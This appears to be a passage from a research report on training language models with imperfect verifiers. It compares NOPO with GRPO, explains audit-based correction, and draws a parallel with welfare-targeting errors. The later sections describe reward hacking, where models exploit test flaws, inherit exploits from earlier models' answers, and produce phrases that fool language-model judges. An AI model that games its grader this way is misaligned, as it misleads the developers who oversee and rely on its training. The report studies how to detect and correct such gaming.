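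The main results use pass@16, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B, the average over five task sets was 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% before training. The advantage depends on how many attempts the model gets.

| Task set and number of attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
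| CodeContests, 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 50.9 |

GRPO is clearly better for a user who wants one answer. NOPO makes it more likely that at least one of many attempts is a correct program, but somebody still has to find it. That may be difficult, because NOPO is meant for tasks without a reliable way to confirm a correct answer. It could still help an engineer who can run more thorough tests on a few candidates.

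In the main results, the models were tested on the same problems they trained on, although only the partial check supplied the rewards. A model trained on CodeContests with NOPO also did better on three other programming sets than one trained with GRPO, averaging 29.5 compared with 23.3. After NOPO training, 16.6 percent of the accepted CodeContests answers were wrong, down from 20.7 percent before training, while GRPO increased that share.

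Some of NOPO's advantage comes from giving more weight to failures. An existing method that penalises rejected answers ten times as strongly as it rewards accepted ones averaged 50.7 in the main test, almost halfway from GRPO's average to NOPO's. NOPO also helps little when the check catches few wrong answers, as on OlympiadBench, where NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and lost by 0.5 with the larger one.

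NOPO would be a poor choice with a strict mathematics checker like the one in *TinyV*, because training would suppress the correct answers that the checker rejects along with the wrong ones. The developer would have traded the problem of accepting wrong answers for the problem of rejecting correct ones.

### Why reducing accepted errors requires outside labels

None of these methods guarantees selective control, Moya and colleagues' term for making accepted errors rarer without losing correct answers. They prove that no method can guarantee it from the training record alone. In the earlier example of four accepted programs, the record is the same whether C and D are faulty or A and B are, so any automatic controller that relies on it makes the same change to the model. If C and D are faulty, that change must make them less likely overall, but not A and B. If A and B are faulty, it must do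 the reverse, and no single change can do both.

The result also covers the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. If K is the distance moved, measured as a KL divergence, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, a model that starts with accepted errors in 39 percent of its answers will stay between 29 and 49 percent. The penalty limits both improvement and damage, but doesn't determine which occurs.

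Audits provide the missing information. In the method Moya and colleagues call projected audit correction, an auditor checks a random share of the accepted answers. If the share is a quarter, each wrong answer found counts four times. The algorithm uses the audited errors to estimate h, the change to the model's parameters that would make accepted errors more common fastest. It also estimates g, the change that would raise the acceptance rate fastest. It then computes

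v = h − (g·h / |g|²) · g,

which removes the part of h that would affect acceptance. After each ordinary training step, it moves the model a short distance in the direction opposite to v. To a first approximation, this leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any fall in accepted errors then means an equal rise in correct answers.

They tested the method on the digit task, where ordinary training had left 2.2 percent of answers correct. The model started at 30.5 percent, and each run lasted 20 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs and includes results for a simpler method that subtracts h without removing the part along g.

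| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct with projection | Correct without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The result for partial auditing is more useful, because auditing every accepted answer already provides the correct label for nearly everything the verifier got wrong. Projection made learning faster at first. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of problems after five rounds was 85 percent with projection and 66 percent without it. But projection did not improve the final results, so the labels seem to matter more.

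The guarantee rests on the demanding assumptions that the audits cover every kind of accepted error the model produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. Random auditing can meet the coverage condition on average if every accepted answer has some chance of being selected, but auditing the same small set of cases throughout may not. In a separate simulation with a fixed set, accepted errors remained common when the set covered only a small part of them. The audits on the digit task were also free and always right, because the researchers could compute every answer.

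The method also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers are correct and accepted, and another 20 percent are correct but rejected. If training changes these shares to 40 and 5 percent, the total share of correct answers falls from 50 to 45 percent. An auditor who checks only accepted answers would see the rise from 30 to 40 percent but miss the fall from 20 to 5, which auditing some rejected answers would reveal.

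### Separating identification from payment

Institutions can also change who is blamed for each error. Brookings proposes that one agency identify recipients and another pay them. The first agency would handle no money, so its staff would be less exposed to accusations of corruption and have less reason to refuse doubtful cases. Independent household surveys would show whether the first agency had found the right people, and random checks of recipients would test the second.

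Brazil and Australia serve as examples, but neither is strong evidence for separating identification from payment. Brazil has a national registry, Cadastro Único, where anyone can apply for many benefits at any time. Bolsa Família selects families through this registry and still missed 44 percent of the people it was meant to reach, according to Kidd and Athias, although similar programmes elsewhere did worse. Australia's Centrelink both screens and pays applicants on behalf of almost 30 agencies that design programmes, so it separates design from delivery but keeps identification and payment together. Brookings does not compare error rates before and after any country split the two tasks. It acknowledges that another agency adds coordination costs, and that even an agency under outside monitoring can pursue its own goals.

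An agency that identifies recipients but faces no consequences for its mistakes may also become too generous, especially if refused applicants complain and wrongly accepted ones do not. The survey therefore has to measure leakage as well as exclusion, and both results have to matter to the agency.

Some eligible people may also go unpaid in the handover between the two agencies, like the families in Pakistan who lacked an identity card or the households in Jharkhand that could not pass the fingerprint check. A random check of recipients would miss both groups, because neither received anything. Auditors of the paying agency should sample from the list of people it was supposed to pay, not from the payments it made.

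### Changing the score and repairing the system

A better score changes future decisions but does not undo earlier ones. If a welfare office starts counting exclusions today, the families it refused last year will stay without benefits unless they reapply or somebody reopens their cases. Similarly, a trained model keeps its learned behavior when its developer fixes the verifier. The developer has to retrain it, and the old behavior can slow this down.

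Suppose each answer to a digit-task question had a 2.2 percent chance of being correct, the average after ordinary training. A group of eight answers would contain a correct one with probability 1 − 0.978⁸, or about 16 percent. Even with a perfect verifier, about five groups in six would give GRPO no learning signal, because every answer in them would score zero. At the starting rate of 30.5 percent, about 95 percent of groups would have contained a correct answer. Correcting the reward is much easier early on than after the model has settled on an exploit. Moya and colleagues began their correction with a model that already made many accepted errors but had not yet collapsed, so their results don't show how well the correction would repair a collapsed model.

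Occasional access to a perfect grader may not be enough either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used one at regular intervals during training. When they used it every ten steps, models that would have stalled kept improving, though more slowly. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the ordinary grader.

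Starting again with a new model removes the old behaviour only if the training data do not reintroduce it. Developers often train models on answers written by earlier ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 1.2 percent of such answers exploited a flaw in the tests. Two of the six models trained on the answers began exploiting the flaw within 100 steps of reward training. Keeping only the answers that were correct, rather than all those that passed the tests, removed the inherited behaviour.

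A repaired grader can have new faults. Researchers retrained a language-model judge on phrases that had fooled it, which cut the average number of wrongful acceptances in later training runs from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen earlier. When they searched again, they found other phrases that made the retrained judge accept 9 to 31 percent of wrong answers. A developer who hardens a judge this way therefore has to keep auditing the answers it accepts from the model in training.
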